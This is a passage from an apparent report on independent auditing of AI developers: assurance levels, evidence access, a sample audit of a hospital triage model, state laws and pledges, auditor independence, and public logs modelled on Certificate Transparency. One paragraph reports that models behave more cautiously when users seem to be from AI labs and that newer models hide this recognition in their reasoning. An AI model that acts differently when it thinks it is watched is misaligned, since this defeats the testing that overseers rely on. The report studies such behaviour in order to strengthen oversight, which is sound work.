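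The biggest difference is between levels 2 and 3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably not catch a company that set out to deceive them. For instance, a level 2 auditor, who reruns a sample of the company's tests, has a good chance of noticing that the company published only the favorable ones but little chance of noticing a training run the company didn't disclose.

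Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. If a company releases a major model about every 110 days, a level 1 audit of each release would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million a year. That is a very small expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could easily exceed the value of the triage contract.

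In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice. Most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer. The few with more access usually tested a model once for dangerous abilities, under a confidential contract, and seldom looked at how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, among the first level 1 audits. METR checked the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk that its own models might sabotage people's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence itself. The review was useful, but it shows that a level 1 auditor has to take much of what the company says on trust.

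Moving to level 2 requires agreed methods and ways to protect trade secrets, as well as enough staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluation organisations and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people who work full-time on the safety of the most capable models.

### Why levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible

At the higher levels, the auditor must be confident that nothing important is missing. This is much harder than checking what the company supplies, because a small action can have a large effect and leave little trace. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Proofs of training and accounting for computing power could help rule out hidden models, but the proofs are still too slow for large runs and the accounting is still too coarse for small ones.

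Secrecy also makes auditing harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest vetting auditors and dividing the sensitive material among them, or using AI to summarise documents without the secret details, though the auditor would then have to check that AI too.

The evidence also has to stay current. One way to keep it current is a data diode, which lets a small, agreed stream of information out of a data centre and nothing in. Another is to station auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants and the largest banks.

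The dates in the table assume that serious investment starts soon. The date for level 4 looks optimistic because that level relies on the secure processors that Scher and Thiergart expected to take years to develop. A health service does not need level 4, which Brundage and colleagues have in mind mainly for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other was cheating.

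### Agreeing access

Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who has the authority to decide. Procedural information describes how the company intends its controls to work. Operational information comes from interviews and incident files and shows what staff do in practice. Technical information includes weights, logs and raw test results. An auditor who gets only structural and procedural information can judge whether the rules are sensible but not whether staff follow them.

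METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether somebody could retrain gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to make it dangerous. METR read about the method and recommended changes without working with the model's weights, so it could comment on the design of the tests but not confirm the results.

A company can also let auditors examine technical material without giving them a copy. It can set up a workspace that has no outside network access, blocks copying and logs everything the auditor does. It can limit the number of queries and days. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, read the hidden reasoning of two models.

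Documents alone may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none. He argues that auditors mainly need access to people. An auditor of the triage model might well learn more from an hour with the engineer who wrote the cleaning script than from the script.

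The audit contract should name the staff the auditor may interview, set deadlines for answers, and state what the auditor may publish. It should also say how refusals will be treated. If a client withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against the client, as financial auditors do.

### What the company can prepare

Much of the evidence should exist before the auditor arrives. Gomez and colleagues studied how an AI company could set up an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. They list examples of the evidence such a team needs at each stage, with a test for each item, and the table gives a selection.

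| Stage | What the company can prepare | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Safety framework, limits on acceptable risk, unredacted board minutes | Whether the framework ever stopped or changed a release |
| Data | Provenance records, privacy assessments, logs of what the filters removed | Whether a worrying output leads back to material that a filter should have caught |
| Training | Saved weights, history of changes to the code, early bias tests | Whether the tested weights match those in service, and whether anybody changed the code without a record |
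| Evaluation | Unredacted red-team reports, results of dangerous-capability tests | Whether the fixes dealt with the cause or only blocked the prompts in the report |
| After release | Access logs, incident reports | Whether incidents led to changes in the model, the controls or the policy |

An auditor can learn a lot about a company's governance with little effort by checking whether its safety framework has ever delayed or changed a model. If the framework has affected none of the ten models a company has released, either all ten were safe from the start or the framework has no influence. Meeting minutes should help the auditor tell which.

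A company can run all of these tests itself first and fix what it finds. In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, auditing cyber-capability tests and auditing safety filters take 100 days of work each, and auditing incident response takes 80. The triage developer is too small for that, but it could ask one person outside the product team to keep the evidence organized and report gaps to the board.

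The internal audit team doesn't have to consist of employees. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal auditing in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. For AI companies, Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists, because the most sensitive files can stay inside the company. Brundage and colleagues do not count internal audit as independent, no matter whom it reports to. The two positions are compatible, because internal auditors can look more often and more deeply while an outside auditor checks a sample of their work. Checking a sample costs less than starting from scratch.

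### Testing the evidence

Auditors ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether people do follow it. A control can pass the first test and fail the second, with disastrous results. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures, and the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known software flaw unpatched until attackers used it.

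Suppose the triage developer requires a doctor to review every dangerous answer within seven days. The auditor reads the rule, then picks 30 case files at random and looks for the doctor's notes. If the developer mishandled 5% of cases, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 79% of the time. The auditor has to pick the files, because a developer who picks them can make sure that all 30 are in order.

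Testing the model directly has become harder, because some models behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when users seemed to be from AI laboratories. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not "think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an auditor needs live samples as well as deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The hospital's records already contain live samples for the triage model.

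### The report and its expiry date

A report should give the scope and exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions with the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. In an invented level 1 report on the triage model, the central paragraph might read like this:

> We examined the triage model with weights hash 3f9a… and system prompt 12, as three hospitals used it in March 2027. We did not examine the developer's other products, and we relied on the developer's written account of the training. In 30 case files we chose, we found no dangerous answer that a doctor had failed to review in time. This conclusion expires on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the weights or the prompt change, a fourth hospital starts using the model, or nurses override more than 10% of answers in any week.

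The wording "we found no" is deliberate because it gives what accountants call limited assurance, meaning that nothing the auditor saw contradicted the claim. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to state that the claim is true. Gomez and colleagues advise auditors who cannot get the technical evidence to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

The developer should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and the final record should include any objections it made. The board gets the full report, and in some cases a regulator does too. Everybody else may get a summary, with the auditor's signed statement that the summary is fair. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that the lead auditor sign the findings personally, a rule that has improved results in financial auditing.

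One proposal is for an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically once its assumptions fail, since a report can become misleading within days. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger this. If every small update cancels the audit, the developer may put off fixing bugs to keep its certificate, so the parties should agree on the triggers before the audit starts.

### Who has to be audited, and who has promised

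Illinois has gone furthest among the American states in requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). The law follows the California and New York models (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026), but it also requires frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, whereas California's SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose any outside evaluation.

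Under the Illinois law, developers must provide a transparency report before release and are audited once a year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. PYMNTS, in a less detailed account, says the law forces companies to prove that their systems are safe before release, which seems too strong. The law also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

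Other states have started with the auditors. California's AB 1405 sets up a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, while SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to independent evaluation of their riskiest models, provided they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

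The White House has chosen voluntary pledges. In September 2026 six companies signed its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Duball describes the result as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board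 committee meet to review compliance.

The pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. Even if the audit started the next day, it would take at least a few weeks at level 1 and months at level 2, so the first results are unlikely to appear before well into 2027. Because hiring an auditor is the easiest part of the promise to keep and the least informative, outsiders should ask about the assurance level, the exclusions and the right to publish when the companies announce their auditors.

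### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An audit improves safety only if somebody acts on its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looks for public evidence that companies act on them. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.

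The researchers kept findings that were unfavourable, were based on tests, involved an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own published frameworks. That left 211, of which 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for responses in which the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the finding.

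They found no specific and proportionate response of this kind for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments did little more, with some sign of influence on policy for 40 of the 211 findings and binding action in just one case.

The 86% could include flaws that companies fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without mentioning who had found them. The researchers also had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate, and other people might judge differently. But for anyone verifying a company's conduct, a silent fix is nearly as unhelpful as no fix, because an outsider can't confirm it. Companies can respond openly. After METR, working with deep access, found in 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs, OpenAI extended its monitoring.

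The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings and following them up. A buyer can write a simple version into a contract: each finding gets an owner, a deadline and a written response, and the auditor tests the fix before closing the finding. One sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, which would matter in the triage case, is that a company's routine deletion destroys the logs of an incident before anybody can investigate. The company can fix this by keeping flagged records for longer, and an auditor could confirm the change in an afternoon.

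### The company pays, chooses and opens the door

In most audits of AI companies today, the company decides whether an audit happens, who carries it out and what the auditor sees. It often pays for the audit too, though charities fund some of the work. An auditor who publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model, so even an honest auditor who hopes to return next year has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in the company's favor.

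Supporters of private auditing reply that auditors' business depends on their reputations. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. But the prospect of ruin did not stop the firm from approving the books. Brundage and colleagues conclude from Enron that auditors become unreliable when they depend on a few large clients.

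AI auditors can hardly avoid depending on a few clients for their fees. In other fields, a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees counts as a threat to its independence. If one firm audited all six companies in the White House accord, earned the same from each and had no other clients, each would pay 16.7% of its fees. To stay within the limit, the firm would need clients outside the small group of leading developers, or the limit would have to be raised.

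Access became the focus of the argument in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside them to check that they had done so. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Krywko collected objections to the proposal, including that of Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo expects evaluators with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends.

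They also distrust Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Amodei has said that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards still expects redaction to become a political and commercial matter. Letting the auditor comment on the redactions would partly address this. In one case, METR read the full version of a safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

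The critics are probably right about the social pressure, but visitors who come for three weeks see too little, which is the weakness of level 1. Both problems would shrink if resident evaluators gathered the evidence and people who had never worked in the building wrote the conclusions.

### Proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues propose several reforms, each of which deals with part of the problem.

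| Remedy | How it would work | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Auditors earn a basic credential and endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity | A company can still choose the friendliest accredited auditor |
| An overseer of auditors | A non-profit with government backing sets standards, repeats some audits and withdraws credentials | It needs legislation, and the industry may capture it |
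| Other sources of payment | Insurers, customers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry pays | The company may still control access |
| Safe harbours | Auditors who follow good practice get protection from lawsuits and from losing their accounts | Drafted too broadly, they could leave nobody liable for harm |

Brundage and colleagues model their proposed overseer of AI auditors on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI version could pay more than government salaries to compete for staff, and several governments would have a say in appointing its board. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits.

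Payment is the least settled of the four. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but there is little evidence on how well any alternative works. Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend one, though they would rule out payment by the audited company for level 3 audits. Safe harbours could come sooner, because a developer can promise in its terms of use not to sue or suspend people who test its models in good faith.

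Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would gain from compulsory audits. Casper, of the Belfer study, is also a co-author. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the people best placed to design rules for auditors often have a stake in those rules because they are auditors themselves.

Even a competent and independent auditor can assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. A useful assessment therefore has to start from how people could be harmed and be broad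 enough to change what companies do. The Center adds that evaluators still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they intend, and to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings.

The health service can meet some of these conditions without waiting for legislators. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health care. As the buyer, the health service can choose the auditor and pay the fee itself. It can also have nurses and patients' groups help set the scope, since they know which mistakes hurt people. The developer still controls access to its staff and servers, so the purchase contract should give the auditor the right to question staff and inspect servers.

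## Using shared public digital services as sources of evidence

A contract can get an auditor into the developer's offices, but most of the records there will be on machines the developer controls. Digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems run in the public interest, could supply some of the evidence instead. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) places this infrastructure between hardware, such as networks and data centres, and the services people use. *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure* (Nagar and Eaves, 2024) identifies three common types: identity systems such as India's Aadhaar, payment systems such as Brazil's Pix, and data exchanges such as Estonia's X-Road.

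### Building the duty into the system

A regulator usually writes a rule, waits for companies to follow it and then inspects them. In *What is the DPI Approach?*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) argue that a regulator can instead build legal duties into a shared system, so that companies comply by taking part. The rule becomes part of the protocol, the procedure that every participant's software has to follow. The regulator can change the policy by changing the protocol, and companies spend less on compliance.

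Suppose the three hospitals release patient records only through an exchange that rejects any request without the number of a valid data agreement. The exchange's log then shows which agreement covered each file the triage developer received.

This works only for duties that a program can check. The exchange can confirm that an agreement exists and hasn't expired, but it can't tell whether patients who agreed to "research" also agreed to a commercial product. Code can also enforce a rule when it shouldn't. If the agreement ends on 30 June and a patient dies after a triage error on 1 July, the exchange would block the developer from examining the patient's record. The designers should let a named person override the rule and give a reason, and the exchange should record every override for review.

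Massally and colleagues wrote about public services in general. A Project Syndicate essay in the Gulf Times, published before India's AI summit in February 2026, applies the idea to governing AI. It recommends the approach to countries that lack large regulators and computing capacity, and predicts that regulators will be able to follow data flows without new supervisory institutions. This prediction is probably too hopeful, because somebody still has to read the records.

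### What a verifier gains

A developer that keeps its own records can backdate them alone, but if an independent service keeps them, the developer has to deceive or corrupt that service too. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a way to record AI systems' decisions, similarly concludes from software signing that signatures become useful in practice only alongside identity systems, trusted keys, and public records that others can monitor. But its own design includes no public service. *AIREP* (2026), another such design, can use an outside log but doesn't provide one. Developers therefore have many new ways to produce signed records but few public services to hold them.

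The table lists five services that could help, with the claim each would support.

| Service | Claim it could support | In use in December 2026 | Missing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity systems and lists of trusted signers | Hospital A really signed this statement | National identity systems, EU lists of approved signing services | A list of who may certify what |
| Registries | This organisation is responsible for this system | China's filing system | Hashes that tie an entry to a model |
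| Public transparency logs | This record existed on this date, and nobody has changed it | Logs of web certificates and signed software | Anyone who rejects unlogged models |
| Governed data exchange | The hospital released this data under this agreement | X-Road and similar systems | A link to the training records |
| Public computing centres | Somebody independent ran this test | Public supercomputers for research | A test service for secret models |

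### Identity and trusted signers

To rely on Hospital A's signature, a verifier has to know that the key belongs to Hospital A. Every EU country publishes a list of the companies it has approved to issue certificates for legally recognised signatures. The verifier's software can trace the hospital's key to a company on the list.

EU law also requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds signed credentials, such as a medical licence, and lets its owner reveal only the facts somebody needs. A doctor who reviews triage errors could prove she is licensed without giving her date of birth. The European Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses in November 2025.

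These systems identify a signer but don't show what the signer is entitled to certify. A verifier would also need a list of accredited AI auditors, like the register in California's AB 1405, and a list of the officials authorized to release a hospital's records.

Approved signers also make mistakes. Fina, a Croatian company on the EU's list, issued 12 web certificates between February 2024 and August 2025 for an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina never asked permission and later said it had been running internal tests.

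An identity system can also be used for surveillance. If the verifier's software had to check every signature with a government server, the government would learn which doctors reviewed which systems and when. Designers can avoid this by having the software check signatures with a downloaded list of keys. Massally and colleagues warn that shared systems can exclude people or be used to spy on them, and recommend leaving data with the organisations that hold it instead of collecting it in one place.

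The public must also be able to check such safeguards. AfricLaw's *Digital Public Infrastructure Through an Open Government Lens* (2026) contrasts Aadhaar, whose published documentation lets outsiders study its privacy and security, with Kenya's Huduma Namba, which critics have faulted for secrecy about data handling and procurement. A state that wants people to trust its evidence about AI should therefore publish the design of the system that produces that evidence.

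### Public registries

The AI Act provides for an EU database in which developers register most systems that are high-risk because of their use, and public bodies register that they use them. Anyone can read most entries, but those on policing and migration are in a restricted section. Because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the database will probably have few entries before December 2027.

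An entry for the triage system would give the developer's name, the system's purpose and the countries where it is on sale. A patient could use it to find out whom to complain to. But the Act doesn't require a hash of the model, so a verifier couldn't tell whether the registered model is the one the nurses use. Adding the current hash and a log receipt to each entry would solve this with little extra work.

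Registration also goes out of date. In a paper covered by Biometric Update, the Center for DPI warns that AI components can change their behaviour over time, "making one-time approval insufficient". If an entry lapsed whenever the hash changed, the developer would at least have to register new versions.

China already has a working registry. Since 2023, companies have had to file public generative AI services that can influence opinion with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes lists of the filed services. Users can check that a service is listed, but they can't read its safety assessment. The assessment also covers political content, so the authority that checks safety also enforces censorship, which is a serious objection to state approval of AI systems. A registry that only publishes what developers submit gives the state much less power over what a model may say, but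 it also does less to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### Governed data exchange

X-Road lets organisations send data directly to one another, without a central data store, and their servers sign, time-stamp and log each message. If the hospitals and the triage developer used such a system, both sides would hold matching evidence of what the hospitals sent. The hospitals' logs would show 1,030,000 records, the same total as in the developer's provenance record. India's data-sharing architecture also records each person's consent.

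An exchange can't reveal undeclared data, such as a fourth hospital's records that the developer bought on a hard drive. A public body can close this gap if it controls the machine used for training as well as the data. Under the EU's European Health Data Space law, companies will be able to apply for permits to use health records inside a secure computing environment, for purposes that include training medical AI. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. The operator of that environment could record every file used in training.

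Hospitals with old software may struggle to join. Nagar and Eaves cite a finding by Britain's National Audit Office that incompatible older systems are a central barrier to using AI in government. If participation is compulsory, somebody has to pay to connect the hospitals that can't afford it, or their patients will be missing from the data.

### Public computing centres

A public computing centre could give auditors a neutral place to re-run training and host secure enclaves on hardware that the developer doesn't own. The EU's AI Factories, Britain's AI Research Resource and the American National AI Research Resource offer computing time, mainly for research and building AI. None yet has a standard service for testing secret models.

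Small checks would take a centre very little time. With 1,000 chips, it could repeat the triage model's whole training run in about two minutes. Re-running a 0.3% sample of a 10²⁶-operation run would take nearly nine days, if the chips could work together on so large a model.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank, recommends a strategy for public access to computing power. It also calls for investment in local evaluation and auditing before developing countries adopt AI systems meant as public goods. According to the forewords, an open licence doesn't make a model usable if the computing power and expertise are elsewhere. The same applies to checking a model, since published weights help only people who have the computing power to run them.

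A company may hesitate to upload its weights to a government's computer, even into an enclave, because the government would have physical access to the machine. The company and the auditor could instead agree to use a centre in a third country, or a university that neither of them funds.

### How public logs caught fake web certificates

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that browsers use to check website certificates, is the best precedent for a shared verification service. It was a response to a July 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates. The attacker made certificates for sites they had no right to, and on 28 August somebody used a fake one for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Ben Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that DigiNotar had known of the break-in for more than a month. The company was bankrupt by 20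 September. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no record of them all.

DigiNotar's failure mattered far beyond its own customers, because any trusted issuer could make a certificate for any site. Browser makers had relied on audits to decide which issuers to trust. According to the Certificate Transparency project's website, those audits tended to examine operating practices and past performance more than technical correctness, and a wrongly issued certificate could go unnoticed for a long time.

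The logs let outsiders look at the certificates themselves. Under the original design, the process has five steps.

1. An issuer sends a draft of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which promises to add the draft within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The issuer puts the receipts into the final certificate.
4. The browser checks the receipts when somebody visits the site, and shows a warning if there are too few.
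5. Monitors, programs that read the logs continuously, alert a site's owner when a new certificate for that site appears.

The logs make wrongly issued certificates hard to hide, though they don't prevent them. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* lists several issuers that the logs exposed. WoSign, a Chinese company, had backdated certificates, and Symantec, an American company, had wrongly issued thousands. Browser makers stopped trusting both. Izenpe, a Spanish issuer that also ran a log, lost its status as a log operator after it reused the log's signing key for testing and accidentally produced two versions of the log.

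### How logging became compulsory

No single organisation could impose the system at once, because browsers would have broken much of the web by rejecting unlogged certificates. Google launched the first log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates its web crawler had found. Chrome then required logging for one premium type of certificate issued from January 2015. Chrome extended the rule to all new certificates from the end of April 2018, and Apple followed in October.

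The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires receipts from two logs if a certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. The receipts must come from at least two different operators. A certificate without them breaks no rule, but it doesn't work in Chrome. This is very close to what Massally and colleagues mean by complying by taking part, although a browser maker rather than a state wrote the policy.

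Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has since made the rule stricter. Since 15 June 2026, issuers have had to log each draft before issuing the certificate. An issuer that doesn't comply risks removal from Chrome's list of trusted issuers, which would make its certificates nearly useless. In June 2026, DigiCert, a large issuer, stopped letting customers opt out of logging.

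### Scale and cost

An AI log would have no trouble with capacity. In July 2026, a single log at Cloudflare held 5.5 billion entries and was growing by about 610,000 an hour. At that rate, adding an entry for each of the 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face would take less than five hours. An inclusion proof for an entry in the Cloudflare log needs 33 hashes, or 1,056 bytes.

The cost of running a Certificate Transparency log is disputed. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, says that the non-profit Let's Encrypt was spending close to $1 million a year on cloud services for its older logs, and that such costs had limited the number of organisations willing to run one. Let's Encrypt has since moved to a design that stores entries in fixed files of 256, which are cheap to store and copy, and adds each certificate to the log before returning the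 receipt. In *Static Certificate Transparency*, MerkleMap, which monitors logs, rejects both the new design and the $1 million figure. It calculates that the databases should cost no more than $100,000 to $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud and under $20,000 on dedicated machines.

Either figure would be affordable for AI. If an AI log cost $1 million a year and received only a million entries, each entry would cost $1. That fee wouldn't exclude small developers, but preparing the evidence behind each entry might.

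### Eighteen months without an alarm

Fina publicly logged its 12 unauthorised certificates, the first in February 2024, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025 because nobody was reading the logs carefully. Cloudflare, which runs a log and sells alerts to other companies, says it failed three times: its alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical internet addresses, it had no good way to filter the many routine entries, and it had therefore left alerts off for some of its own sites. It also mishandled the first two reports from outsiders.

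Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use the address do not, so those programs would have accepted unlogged certificates too. Fina says it destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare cannot confirm this. No evidence has emerged that anyone misused the certificates.

Dishonest operators could also defeat the system. The security company Hardenize notes that, under the original design, an issuer and two log operators could collude to produce receipts for a certificate that never appears in public. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, finds that a receipt covers the certificate's own fields but not the chain of certificates used to authenticate it, so nobody can hold the log liable for the chain. The designers of an AI log would need to decide whether a receipt covers only a model's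 hash or also the claims attached to it.

### Sigstore's log for software and models

The signing system Sigstore has its own public log called Rekor. A developer signs in with an existing account, such as a work account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a signing key. The developer signs the file, and Rekor records the event. Google (2025) explains that developers then don't have to protect a secret key for years, and that anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files.

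Major distributors of ordinary software have adopted Sigstore. Its list of adoptions includes Homebrew (May 2024), PyPI (November 2024) and Maven Central (January 2025), followed by model signing in NVIDIA's catalogue (July 2025). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer that can sign a model of any size. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, when a publisher uses Sigstore's accounts, the verifier also checks that Rekor recorded the signature.

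However, publishers can use the tool without the public log. NVIDIA lets users confirm that a model came from the company by checking it with NVIDIA's own certificate, and the format also accepts privately managed keys. But without the log, if a thief used a private key to sign a malicious model, no public record would alert the key's owner.

Rekor is also harder to monitor than it should be. One NVIDIA project wanted to watch for signatures that others had made in its name. The log's first version can't be searched by that kind of identity, so the project had to read every entry, and a day's entries would have taken about 50 days to check. Version 2 fixes this by letting monitors download entries in bulk, and the project moved to it. Sigstore is nevertheless keeping version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future, because switching would break existing software and a change to new cryptography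 will soon break it anyway. OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* describes a searchable copy of the log that researchers can use in the meantime.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Web certificates are much easier to police than AI models.

| | Web certificate | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the log contains | The certificate's full contents | Often only a hash |
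| Who can recognise a bad entry | The site's owner | Often only the developer |
| Who rejects an unlogged item | A few browsers, for nearly all users | Nobody, unless the buyer arranges it |
| How long people need the record | Until the certificate expires | Possibly for decades, if a patient sues |

Outsiders who have only a hash can still spot some kinds of fraud. Hospital A can notice a statement in its name that it never made, and the health service can notice that the developer registered two different hashes as version 3. But a public record doesn't make a model trustworthy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that no method is generally effective at finding hidden backdoors, even in published weights.

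AI users have no equivalent of a browser to check models for them. The health service could provide this check for its own staff by having the hospitals' software reject triage answers from any model whose hash lacks receipts from two logs. A public buyer could set this rule for one high-risk use first, as Chrome started with one type of certificate. Model-sharing sites and cloud companies could apply similar rules to far more users, though they would lose business to competitors without such rules.

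A strict rule could be dangerous in a hospital, where a patient can't wait for a log to come back online. Chrome stops enforcing its rule if it hasn't received a new list of logs for 70 days. The hospitals' software could likewise accept an answer without receipts during an outage, warn the nurse and flag the case for review. Somebody would have to track how often this happened, because a developer could otherwise use outages as an excuse for missing receipts.

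Retention is a problem for certificate logs too. In June 2026, outsiders complained publicly that they couldn't copy the entries in DigiCert's old logs before the company planned to close them (*DigiCert*, 2026). DigiCert postponed some of the closures and allowed faster downloads. An AI log should commit from the start to a retention period and let other organisations keep complete copies.

### Who could run the services and pay for them

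An AI log, registry or test centre needs an operator that is independent of the companies it checks and will outlast them. The four candidate operators have different weaknesses.

| Operator | Existing example | Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | The EU's lists of trusted signers | Taxpayers | It can make participation compulsory | Surveillance or political control |
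| A consortium of companies | Sigstore, part of the industry-backed OpenSSF | Member companies | It already has the engineers and machines | Large members may write the rules to suit themselves |
| A non-profit | Let's Encrypt's certificate logs | Sponsors and donors | It has no product to protect | Its funding may end |
| An international body | None yet for evidence about AI | Member states | Rival governments might both accept it | Slow decisions, and vetoes by members |

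A state-run service is less independent when the state is also the customer. In the triage case, the same government could own the hospitals, run the registry and operate the computing centre. A patient harmed by the model would then depend on that government for nearly all their evidence. The Global Governance Institute's *Justice-Ready Digital Public Infrastructure* proposes guarding against political capture by spreading cryptographic control among several groups, so that a new government could not quietly rewrite the records. This is still a proposal, as are most plans for public services that would verify AI.

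When the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, only 39% of page loads were encrypted. By 2025 the figure was over 95% in many parts of the world, and Let's Encrypt served 762 million websites, according to its parent organisation, ISRG (2025). If certificates had not been free and automatic, requiring every site to have one would have shut out many small sites. A verification scheme for AI could avoid the same problem by giving small developers free signing tools and log entries. But Let's Encrypt still asks for sponsors and donations in *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, and donations are an uncertain way to fund records that a court may need in 2045.

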